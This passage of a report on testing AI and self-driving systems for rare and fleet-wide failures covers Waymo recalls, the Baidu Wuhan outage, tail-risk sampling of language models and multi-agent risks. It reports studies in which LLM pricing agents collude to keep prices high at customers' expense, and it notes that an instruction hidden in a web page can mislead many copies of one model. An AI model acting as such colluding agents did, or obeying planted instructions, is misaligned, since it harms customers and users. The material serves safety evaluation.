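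An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 percent of their forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and they occurred 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler fit. The error in the last row is tiny partly because forecasts can't miss by many powers of ten when the probabilities are already large. Where no instruction in the test set had raised the probability of the misaligned option above 50 percent, the error rose to 0.19.

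The researchers also tested the more realistic version by sampling at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking each for a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, and they correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether some query would succeed more than half the time.

These forecasts extend to at most about 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion conversations means extending them by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking it at that scale would have been too expensive. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a forecast that far out is better treated as a warning than as a measurement.

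### Probabilities too small to sample

With 100 answers per query, a developer can't measure probabilities much below 1 percent. Importance sampling can estimate lower ones, and it suits language models because anyone with access to a model's weights can calculate the exact probability of any answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe version of the model. They measure the average difference between the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, then add that difference to its activity while it writes. They sample answers from this unsafe version and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. They can also blend the original model into the sampling so that every answer the original could give has some chance of being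 drawn.

These methods needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Such low probabilities are common. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

The estimated chance of a harmful answer depended heavily on wording. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, about spreading xenophobia, it was under one in a million. A paraphrase that asked for the same thing, without trying to trick the model, raised it to 19 percent. A forecast's accuracy is therefore limited by how varied the wordings in the test set are. Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of their paraphrases to predict the worst results among the other 70 percent, and the predictions held up, but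 this extrapolates by little more than a factor of two.

Yang and colleagues estimated failure probabilities as low as one in a billion by retraining a copy of the model to make the failure common. To check such small estimates, they needed failures whose true probability they could work out independently, so most of their "failures" are the appearance of a particular word in a short text by a small model. For 50-token texts and words with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, they needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95 percent of the time, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Including training, the overall saving was more than 800-fold.

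The method's efficiency gain over ordinary sampling shrank to 11-fold at best when the event required three words in any order, and for the more common events of this kind the method was less efficient than ordinary sampling. An agent that deletes a database after gaining permission is probably closer to the three-word case, because several things have to happen and they can happen in many ways.

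*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare failures without building an unsafe model. The method starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies answers in the sparse groups, drops some from the crowded ones, and redistributes the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. A poor grouping makes the method slower but doesn't bias the estimate.

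All of this work holds the query fixed and studies randomness in the answer. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead always took the model's most likely next token and estimated how often random inputs would make it a particular token. Searching for inputs that produced that token, then reweighting them, worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues Wu and Hilton's work for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and again uses the model's internal activity.

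### Failures nobody has defined

These methods all estimate how often a predefined failure occurs among an assumed set of inputs. Engineers can sometimes correct a wrong assumption about the inputs without running new trials. If pedestrians step into the road ten times as often as expected, the engineer in the earlier example can multiply the weights by ten. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes dropping the probabilities and measuring how much of the space of possible situations is dangerous. The result no longer depends on assumed traffic, but a car that mishandles an everyday merge could score the same as one that mishandles a situation that never occurs.

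A missing definition of failure is harder to fix. Accelerated driving simulation handles this problem best, because "collision" is broad enough that engineers don't need to know in advance how one will happen. Liu and colleagues found several unsafe scenarios for Autoware that they hadn't known about. But simulation can only find new combinations of what the simulator contains. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and left out weather, roadworks and much else. A test that counts only collisions would also pass a car that stops in front of a fire station.

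Importance sampling for language models can find unexpected routes to a harm that the developer has named, but it counts answers that are harmful in other ways as safe. Weighted ensemble sampling has a modest advantage because every word comes from the original model. A developer who later thinks of another failure can rescore the old answers and still get an unbiased estimate, though few of them may show the new failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) separates estimating how often rare outputs occur from exploring what they look like. Exploration seems more promising for finding failures nobody has imagined, but the paper's sampler still needs a score that specifies which outputs to look for.

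Extreme-value forecasting helps least with failures that nobody has thought to test for. It needs a test for the bad output and about ten queries with a measurable chance of producing it. When Jones and colleagues found fewer than ten such queries for a substance after sampling 100 answers per query, they sampled up to 500. Without a test, forecasters can't measure elicitation probabilities, so they have no trend to extend.

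## Road failures that returned after a software fix

After a failure on the road, engineers study the recording, write a patch, and add the case to their regression tests, a collection of past problems that each new version must handle before release. The patched software can pass these tests, go out to the whole fleet, and still fail in a slightly different version of the same situation. This happened to Waymo with closed freeway lanes in 2026, and federal regulators are investigating whether it also happened with school buses.

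Most of the details come from recall reports that Waymo files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Waymo owns the cars, so it carries out a recall by sending them new software or changing where they may drive, often before it files the report.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway service in three US cities in November 2025. Semafor's *Waymo's self-driving cars to operate on highways for first time* (2025) described highways as easier for AI than city streets because they have clear signs and lanes, but roadworks remove that advantage.

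| Date in 2026 | Cars involved | What they did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 | Drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| May 18 | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Paused freeway service, then released new software in June |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Updated the software on November 6 |
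| November 9 | 3 | Entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Halted freeway service nationwide after California banned it |

The first repair dealt with cars that hadn't recognized a closure. But NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the May entries. The software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, or it may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Better information about closures won't stop a car that detects the cones but drives between them to avoid another hazard. SFist (2026) quotes a Bay Area passenger whose car sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police pursued it.

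In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles over the 13 entries. The new software recognized freeway construction zones better, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began updating the cars on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25, and finished the update on June 29.

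Waymo cars kept entering closed lanes that autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight entries between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 10, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

Press accounts differ on what Waymo changed on November 6. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing for the freeway recall, number 26E086, which describes an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the same date for a different update, which improved how the cars respond to police directing traffic. Both may be right, since Waymo could have completed both changes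 that day. The phrase "reduce exposure" suggests that the freeway update steered cars away from closures and may not have made them better at recognizing one.

In mid-November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones with workers present. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, and on November 19 it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The June recall had covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while this one also includes the sixth. As of late November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on one.

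### School buses

The school-bus fault appeared after a software release in August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users intend to do, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a separate feature meant to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. After the release, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

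Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case of the fault on September 22, and in October its engineers traced a rise in such incidents to the new behavior. They wrote and validated a fix, then installed it across the fleet between November 5 and 17. Waymo said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

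By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of the 19 came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo said updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars didn't receive it until November 17.

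The January incidents are stronger evidence. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo tested its software with Austin's school buses in December, but the district's count of illegal passes had reached 24 by the middle of January. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents on January 12 and 14, which happened about two months after Waymo finished installing the fix.

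In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall had solved the problem of school-bus violations, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden, that a query is not a finding, and that Waymo reports no school-bus citations since March.

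NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the fix is compatible with a patch that worked in most encounters and failed in some, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose that NHTSA identified 30 incidents, 12 in the nine weeks before Waymo finished the update and 18 in the 38 or so school weeks since. Then 60 percent would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from 1.3 to about 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds. The statement is also compatible with a patch that did nothing, in which case about 80 percent of the incidents should have come after the update. The absence of recent citations is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out further violations, since the first known case didn't lead to a citation either.

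### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. So the sensors worked, and the fault was in how the software responded.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, it had put an interim remedy in place, changing the cars' maps and keeping the cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

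Waymo can impose a restriction like this without anticipating every way a car might misjudge water, but it has to predict where floods will occur. A car that meets a flood outside the restricted area may still drive into it. The November freeway halt is simpler, because a car that never enters a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, however the road crew has marked it.

### Why a bad patch can pass good tests

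Regression tests show that the new software handles the cases engineers put in them. Engineers can vary each recorded case in simulation, for example by moving the cones or changing the light, but the variations stay fairly close to what the cars have already encountered. Road closures also include kinds that no car has recorded. For example, a road crew might use barrels, an arrow board or a parked police car, or a truck might hide the first few cones.

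Waymo's other November recall involved a car that was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A collision followed. Software could pass any number of tests in which the officer stays visible and still fail when the view is blocked for a moment, even though the difference is small.

The Good-Turing estimate uses the number of types seen exactly once to estimate roughly how much of a category remains unseen. The 13 entries in the June recall happened on three dates. If each date counts as one case, the cars drove past ramp closure signs twice and between cones once. Since one of the three cases was the only one of its type, about a third of the failure rate, by this estimate, belonged to types that hadn't yet appeared and would have remained even after a perfect repair of both known types. Three cases are far too few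 for a precise figure, but they suggest that engineers had not seen the whole category by June.

Patches can also create new problems, especially when they change priorities. The June software gave construction zones more weight relative to other hazards, and the school-bus fix gave staying still more weight than getting out of the way. Each change is right for the incidents that prompted it. But if a truck swerves toward a car driving beside an empty closed lane, that lane may be the safest place to go, and software that avoids it too strictly could cause a crash. Older regression tests should catch some of these conflicts if they include the right combination of conditions.

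A software change also weakens the evidence from earlier miles, so the patched software has very little exposure to judge it by. The fleet had eight entries in the 37 days up to November 6, or one every 4.6 days. If that day's update had no effect, the fleet would still have had about a 52 percent chance of going the next three days without an entry. Waymo would have needed two weeks without an entry to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and 20 weeks to show that it had fallen tenfold.

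Even those figures are probably too low, since the entries aren't independent. In the spring, seven happened on a single day.

A developer could test a system in a dangerous situation more often by setting that situation up, as in importance sampling, but only in variants that someone has thought of. Waymo's December tests with Austin's school buses look like an attempt at this, though their main purpose may have been to collect data for later fixes.

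TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that Waymo is expanding faster than its software can handle unusual cases, and that freeway construction is too common to count as one. Roadworks are common as a category, because any car that regularly uses freeways will often meet them, although each layout may be rare. Waymo needs a fix that works for roadworks in general, but its incident records can only provide individual examples.

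### How the crash record can still be good

Despite these incidents, Waymo claims that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In June 2026, TNW reported the company's figure of 13 times fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, a reduction of about 92 percent, over more than 170 million autonomous miles. By September, according to Rivers, Waymo was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes.

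Such a comparison sets a fleet's crashes per mile, at a given severity, against the same rate for human drivers. The result depends heavily on which human miles go into the benchmark. Rural highways have high death rates, so including them would make a fleet that works mostly in cities look safer by comparison. Waymo describes its human benchmarks as statistically comparable, which is the right aim.

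Crash counts also include collisions that the self-driving car did nothing to cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes two crashes in which nothing hit the Waymo. In one, a pickup truck fell off a bridge, and in the other, a driver rear-ended a vehicle two places behind the Waymo. Crash statistics include blameless human drivers too, so this doesn't necessarily bias the comparison with human drivers, but the raw count overstates the harm done by Waymo's software.

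A fault can recur without changing the crash rate, because the rate counts only crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault that led to its 2025 recall, and no collisions or injuries from the 11 times its vehicles entered closed lanes in October and November.

Waymo's average injury rate would stay well below the human rate even if some entries did cause injuries. At 450,000 rides a week and an assumed five miles a ride, the fleet would have driven about 13 million miles between October 1 and November 9. Eleven entries over that distance come to about 85 per 100 million miles. Because all 11 were harmless, they are compatible with up to a 24 percent chance of injury per entry, which would add about 20 injuries per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate of reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles. If Waymo's rate from all other causes were a tenth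 of that, or 7.7, its total would be about 28, which is 64 percent below the human rate.

If one closed-lane entry in 78 killed someone, such as a road worker, this fault alone would bring Waymo's death rate up to the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Eleven harmless entries can't rule that out, because even if one entry in 78 were fatal, there would be an 87 percent chance of no deaths in 11 entries.

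## Failures that appear only when many copies run at once

Some failures happen only when many cars are running. A large fleet can overload something that all its cars share, such as a team of human helpers. One outage can stop many cars at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Cars or software agents can also react to each other and behave in ways that none of them would alone. By contrast, a single Waymo car can drive into a closed freeway lane, so one test car could have exposed that fault given enough miles.

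### Overloading a shared resource

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

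Waymo (2026), in a filing with California's utilities regulator, reports that 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on emergency dispatch records. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
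| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car, and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
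| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |

Some accounts of the evening overstate the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo's figure of 1,593 is the number of stops lasting two minutes or more, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After over 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, but people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

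The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could handle them. The main problem was the backlog of requests, but it wasn't the only one, because the car at the substation was in the way hours before the requests surged.

Waymo's phone line for emergency services also backed up. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One public transit vehicle was stuck behind a stopped Waymo for 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these counts too low because its staff had more urgent things to do than fill in reports, but it concedes that it can't cleanly separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout.

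#### A queue with invented numbers

Waymo hasn't published how often its cars requested help that evening or how many people were answering, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 operators, who each take a minute per request. Together, the operators can answer 1,200 requests an hour. In a blackout, each moving car sends a request every 10 minutes. If every car got an instant answer, the fleet would send 6,000 requests an hour, five times what the operators can handle.

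Simple subtraction would leave 2,400 requests waiting after half an hour. That can't happen with 1,000 cars, because a car that is waiting doesn't ask again. If x cars are waiting, the other 1,000 − x send (1,000 − x)/10 requests a minute, and the operators clear 20. The number waiting therefore changes at this rate:

dx/dt = (1,000 − x)/10 − 20

If the queue starts empty, the number of cars waiting after t minutes is x = 800 × (1 − e^(−t/10)). About 500 cars are waiting after 10 minutes and 760 after half an hour. The queue levels off at 800, when each newly stopped car waits about 40 minutes and only 200 cars are still moving.

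This kind of queue gives little warning, because it stays short until demand passes the operators' capacity and then grows quickly:

| How often a moving car asks for help | Requests a minute if no car had to wait | Cars waiting once the queue settles |
|---|---|---|
| Every 60 minutes | 17 | About 20, nearly all of them being answered |
| Every 40 minutes | 25 | 200 |
| Every 20 minutes | 50 | 600 |
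| Every 10 minutes | 100 | 800 |

A 20-car pilot in the same blackout would send at most two requests a minute. Two operators could just about keep up, and a car would wait roughly a minute for help. The pilot would look fine, partly because it has one operator for every 10 cars, while the full fleet has one for every 50. A developer has a good reason to let that ratio fall as the fleet grows. Requests from separate cars arrive together in a blackout, but they normally arrive at different times, so 100 operators would spend most of an ordinary day idle.

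Waymo's real ratio seems to be similar. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Two weeks later, at a city supervisors' hearing, the company declined to give the ratio. Neither source covers the night of the blackout. Outsiders also can't work out how close other fleets are to overload, because they don't know how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies that were asked for this figure, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to provide it.

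A real queue is also harder to clear than the invented one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that some of the stuck robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He suspects that companies sort and assign the cars' requests badly when there are too many of them, which could make delays compound. An operator who answers requests in order of arrival may spend a minute on a car that still can't move because the car ahead is waiting too. Smith was partly speculating, and wrote most of the piece before Waymo had explained what happened.

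#### What testing could have found

This failure was unusually easy to test for. Engineers could have sent simulated requests to the remote assistants at a rising rate until answers slowed down. This load test needs no blackout and very few cars. In the invented example, the limit would be 20 requests a minute. Engineers could then compare that limit with the rate of requests from the whole fleet if every traffic light in a district went dark.

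The difficulty in designing a test for these failures is choosing what to include. A load test of the remote assistants alone would have missed the jammed emergency line, the power cuts at Waymo's facilities and the gridlock around the cars. A fleet simulation, which puts hundreds of simulated cars on one map, could show where they would block each other if it included the time cars spend waiting. The city had some warning about the emergency line. During an earlier emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting effective help, according to SFMTA.

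Varied software and staggered updates, two common protections against fleet-wide faults, would have done very little here. No bad update caused the backlog, and cars running different software would still have joined the same queue if they relied on the same people.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in dark-signal requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking the region looks better than hiring, because in the invented example, cars that send a request every 60 minutes instead of every 10 need no extra operators. But a mistaken mark would change the behavior of every car in the region at once.

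Two months before the blackout, the MITRE report *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) advised companies to treat remote assistance as safety-critical and to set staffing ratios that prevent overload. After the blackout, engineering professors Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings called for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans and exercises that grow with the fleet. Either proposal would test for problems that depend on fleet size, which miles per car can't measure.

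### Common-cause failures

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more and that some passengers spent nearly two hours inside. The doors opened, but some people were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars stranded on elevated highways and in the middle lanes of ring roads. Police reported no injuries.

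Passengers had trouble getting help here too. One pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up, and called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

The cause is still not public. Police gave a "system failure" as their preliminary finding. Baidu had published neither the cause nor details of its repairs by early September, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The same article quotes a passenger whom customer service had told about a network fault. A commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. This is the most plausible account so far because it explains why the cars stopped together, but neither Baidu nor the police have confirmed it. It doesn't explain why only about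 100 of more than 1,000 cars in the city seem to have stopped. The others may have been parked or connected to different servers, or the count may be incomplete.

Stopping is often reasonable for one self-driving car that has lost its connection. But when a hundred cars stop at once on busy roads, they obstruct traffic, and the company may not have enough staff to clear them.

The regulators' response covered the whole industry. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported in April that China had stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles. Companies could not add cars, begin new trials or expand to new cities, though existing services elsewhere kept running. An industry-wide safety review ended in late June, and some cities then began issuing permits again, according to The Star's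 *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By August, people could hail Baidu's cars in several outlying districts of Wuhan. No cause has been published, so people outside the review cannot easily judge whether other fleets have the same weakness.

#### Why a pilot barely reveals correlation

Suppose each of N cars has a chance p of failing on a given evening. The expected number of failures is Np, whether the cars fail separately or together. Correlation changes how widely the number varies from one evening to the next. Let r be the correlation between any two cars' failures, where 0 means that knowing about one car's failure says nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always fail together. The variance of the number of failures is:

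Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each car contributes p(1 − p) to the variance. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of cars adds r × p(1 − p), because cars that tend to fail together increase the number of failures on bad evenings. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the fleet's size, so in a large enough fleet the pairs account for most of the variance even when r is small.

Suppose each car fails on 1 percent of evenings. In one fleet the failures are independent. In another, most failures are also separate, but once in 1,000 evenings an outage stops every car, which makes r about 0.1. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the average:

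| Cars | Average failures per evening | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with the shared outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 32 |

With one car, r has no effect. With ten, its effect is small and hard to measure. A ten-car pilot that runs for 100 evenings would have about ten failures on average in either case, and there is a 90 percent chance that its engineers would never see the shared outage, which would stop 1,000 cars in the full fleet. If they don't see it, they might reasonably conclude from the few breakdowns they do see that cars fail independently.

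A larger pilot doesn't provide more trials for a shared outage, because each evening is one trial however many cars are on the road. A fleet of 1,000 cars collects miles a hundred times faster than a fleet of ten, but it still gets only one trial per evening. To show with 95 percent confidence that such outages happen less than once in 1,000 evenings, a developer needs about 3,000 evenings without one, by the rule of three, which takes just over eight years. Waymo's 170 million miles are therefore strong evidence of how its cars drive, but much weaker evidence of how often the services behind them will fail.

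#### Disconnecting cars and dividing fleets

Engineers can disconnect one car on a closed course to learn what it does when it loses its connection. If the commentary on Wuhan is right, the car would have stopped in its lane. A fleet simulation could then have shown what a hundred such cars would do to traffic on a ring road. Neither test can show how often the connection will fail for every car at once, or which shared services nobody has listed.

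China's draft safety standard requires a car's own system to handle the situation when communications become unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 数智研究社. This is sensible because a car that can reach the roadside alone is safer whatever caused the outage. The rule doesn't cover faults in the onboard software, which every car also shares.

Developers can lower r by dividing the fleet. If the 1,000 cars in the example use four separate cloud services that fail independently, each outage stops 250 cars. Outages come four times as often, so the average number of failures stays the same, but the standard deviation halves from 32 to about 16. Staggered updates similarly limit how many cars new software can stop at once. If an update makes every car that installs it stop, a developer who updates 50 cars first will strand only those 50. Staggering wouldn't help against an outage in a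 service that old and new versions both use, or against a fault that appears only once several hundred cars run the new version.

Using different software helps less than one might expect, because separately built systems can make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did. Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even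 when they came from different companies.

A business that buys its agents from three suppliers may get much less independence than it pays for, and the problem could get worse as the models improve. Copies of one language model are even more alike, since they share the same learned weights. An instruction hidden in a web page that misleads one copy will probably mislead many others that read it. Using several suppliers does still protect against an outage at one of them.

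### Agents that respond to one another

Units can also fail together without an overload or outage, because each one changes the situation the others face. Suppose a crash closes a main road, and 300 cars each calculate that a side street is five minutes faster. The side street lets through 10 cars a minute. Each car's calculation is correct if no other car turns, but when all 300 turn, the last one waits half an hour. In a ten-car pilot, the longest wait would be one minute.

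In 2024, residents near a Waymo parking lot in San Francisco complained that empty cars were honking at each other at four in the morning. Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle backed toward them, which is sensible in traffic, but in a crowded lot the cars triggered each other's horns. No test of a single car would have found the problem. The only harm was lost sleep, and Waymo changed the software.

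*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts such failures by what the agents are trying to achieve. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate (miscoordination), agents with different goals can end up in conflict, and agents can cooperate when people don't want them to (collusion). The paper also lists seven risk factors, including destabilizing feedback, network effects and differences in what the agents know. The classification is useful for testing because each failure looks different. In collusion, for example, every agent may be doing its assigned job very well.

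#### Pricing

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices. They first checked that a model could price well with no competitor, then put two models in charge of competing firms for 300 rounds. In each round, the models saw past prices and profits but could not message each other. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, earning higher profits at customers' expense. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high the prices went.

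When the researchers examined the models' reasoning, they found that each model avoided undercutting the other out of concern about starting a price war, which helped keep prices up. That motive doesn't exist when a model sets prices alone, so a developer who tested each pricing agent separately would see only a competent one. The experiment shows that this behavior can arise without anybody asking for it, but it used a simple simulated market. Real markets have more sellers and noisier data, which usually make collusion harder.

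#### Markets with many agents

Microsoft researchers built a larger market for *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). In their initial experiments, 100 agents acting for customers dealt with 300 acting for businesses. The customers' agents searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them and chose among their offers. The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers when given ideal search results. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew.

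All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying fast gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that making a better offer did. A test with a single seller can't reveal this bias because there is only one offer. Sellers in a real market would presumably notice the bias and compete on speed, so the quality of their offers could get worse over time even though no model had changed.

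#### Shared tasks

Agents that share a goal can pass mistakes along. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of teams across 180 combinations of model, team structure and task. Teams with a central coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which agents can split into parallel parts. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Agents that worked separately without anyone checking their results amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold for teams with a coordinator.

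A high score for one agent doesn't predict how a team of the same agents will perform, and adding more agents can help or hurt. The coordinator helps, but it is also one more shared component, and if it fails or gets overloaded, the whole team stops.

#### Testing interactions

Fleet simulation suits these failures because they come from interactions between copies, and a developer can run thousands of copies together without harming anyone. A simulation with a full parking lot would probably have triggered the honking. A load test would reveal less, because it measures whether a service can handle many requests, and the pricing models were already doing that.

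The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and 1,000 form nearly 500,000, before counting groups of three or more. Researchers can't run every combination, so they have to judge which ones matter. They also need to measure an outcome for the whole group, such as the average price or the time an ambulance takes to cross the city. If they only score each agent separately, they can miss the failure even when it occurs in their simulation.

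Varied software may keep vehicles from all doing the same thing, since 300 cars with different route planners are less likely to pick the same side street. But it can also make coordination harder. When Hammond and colleagues trained language models on the driving conventions of different countries, models with different training often failed to coordinate when an emergency vehicle needed to get past.

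A gradual release can catch interactions that grow steadily with the number of agents, as long as the developer watches group outcomes at each step. It is less likely to catch interactions that appear suddenly past some threshold. It also covers only the developer's own agents. A company can hold its pricing agent at 1 percent of a market for months and see normal competition because the other sellers are people. If those sellers later switch to similar agents, the company's agent will face a kind of competitor that was absent from testing, even though the company has changed nothing.

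## Gradual change after deployment

A system can pass every gate on its merits and still become unsafe later through drift, as a pricing agent might when its human competitors switch to agents. Five things can drift, and rerunning the original test would miss most of the changes:

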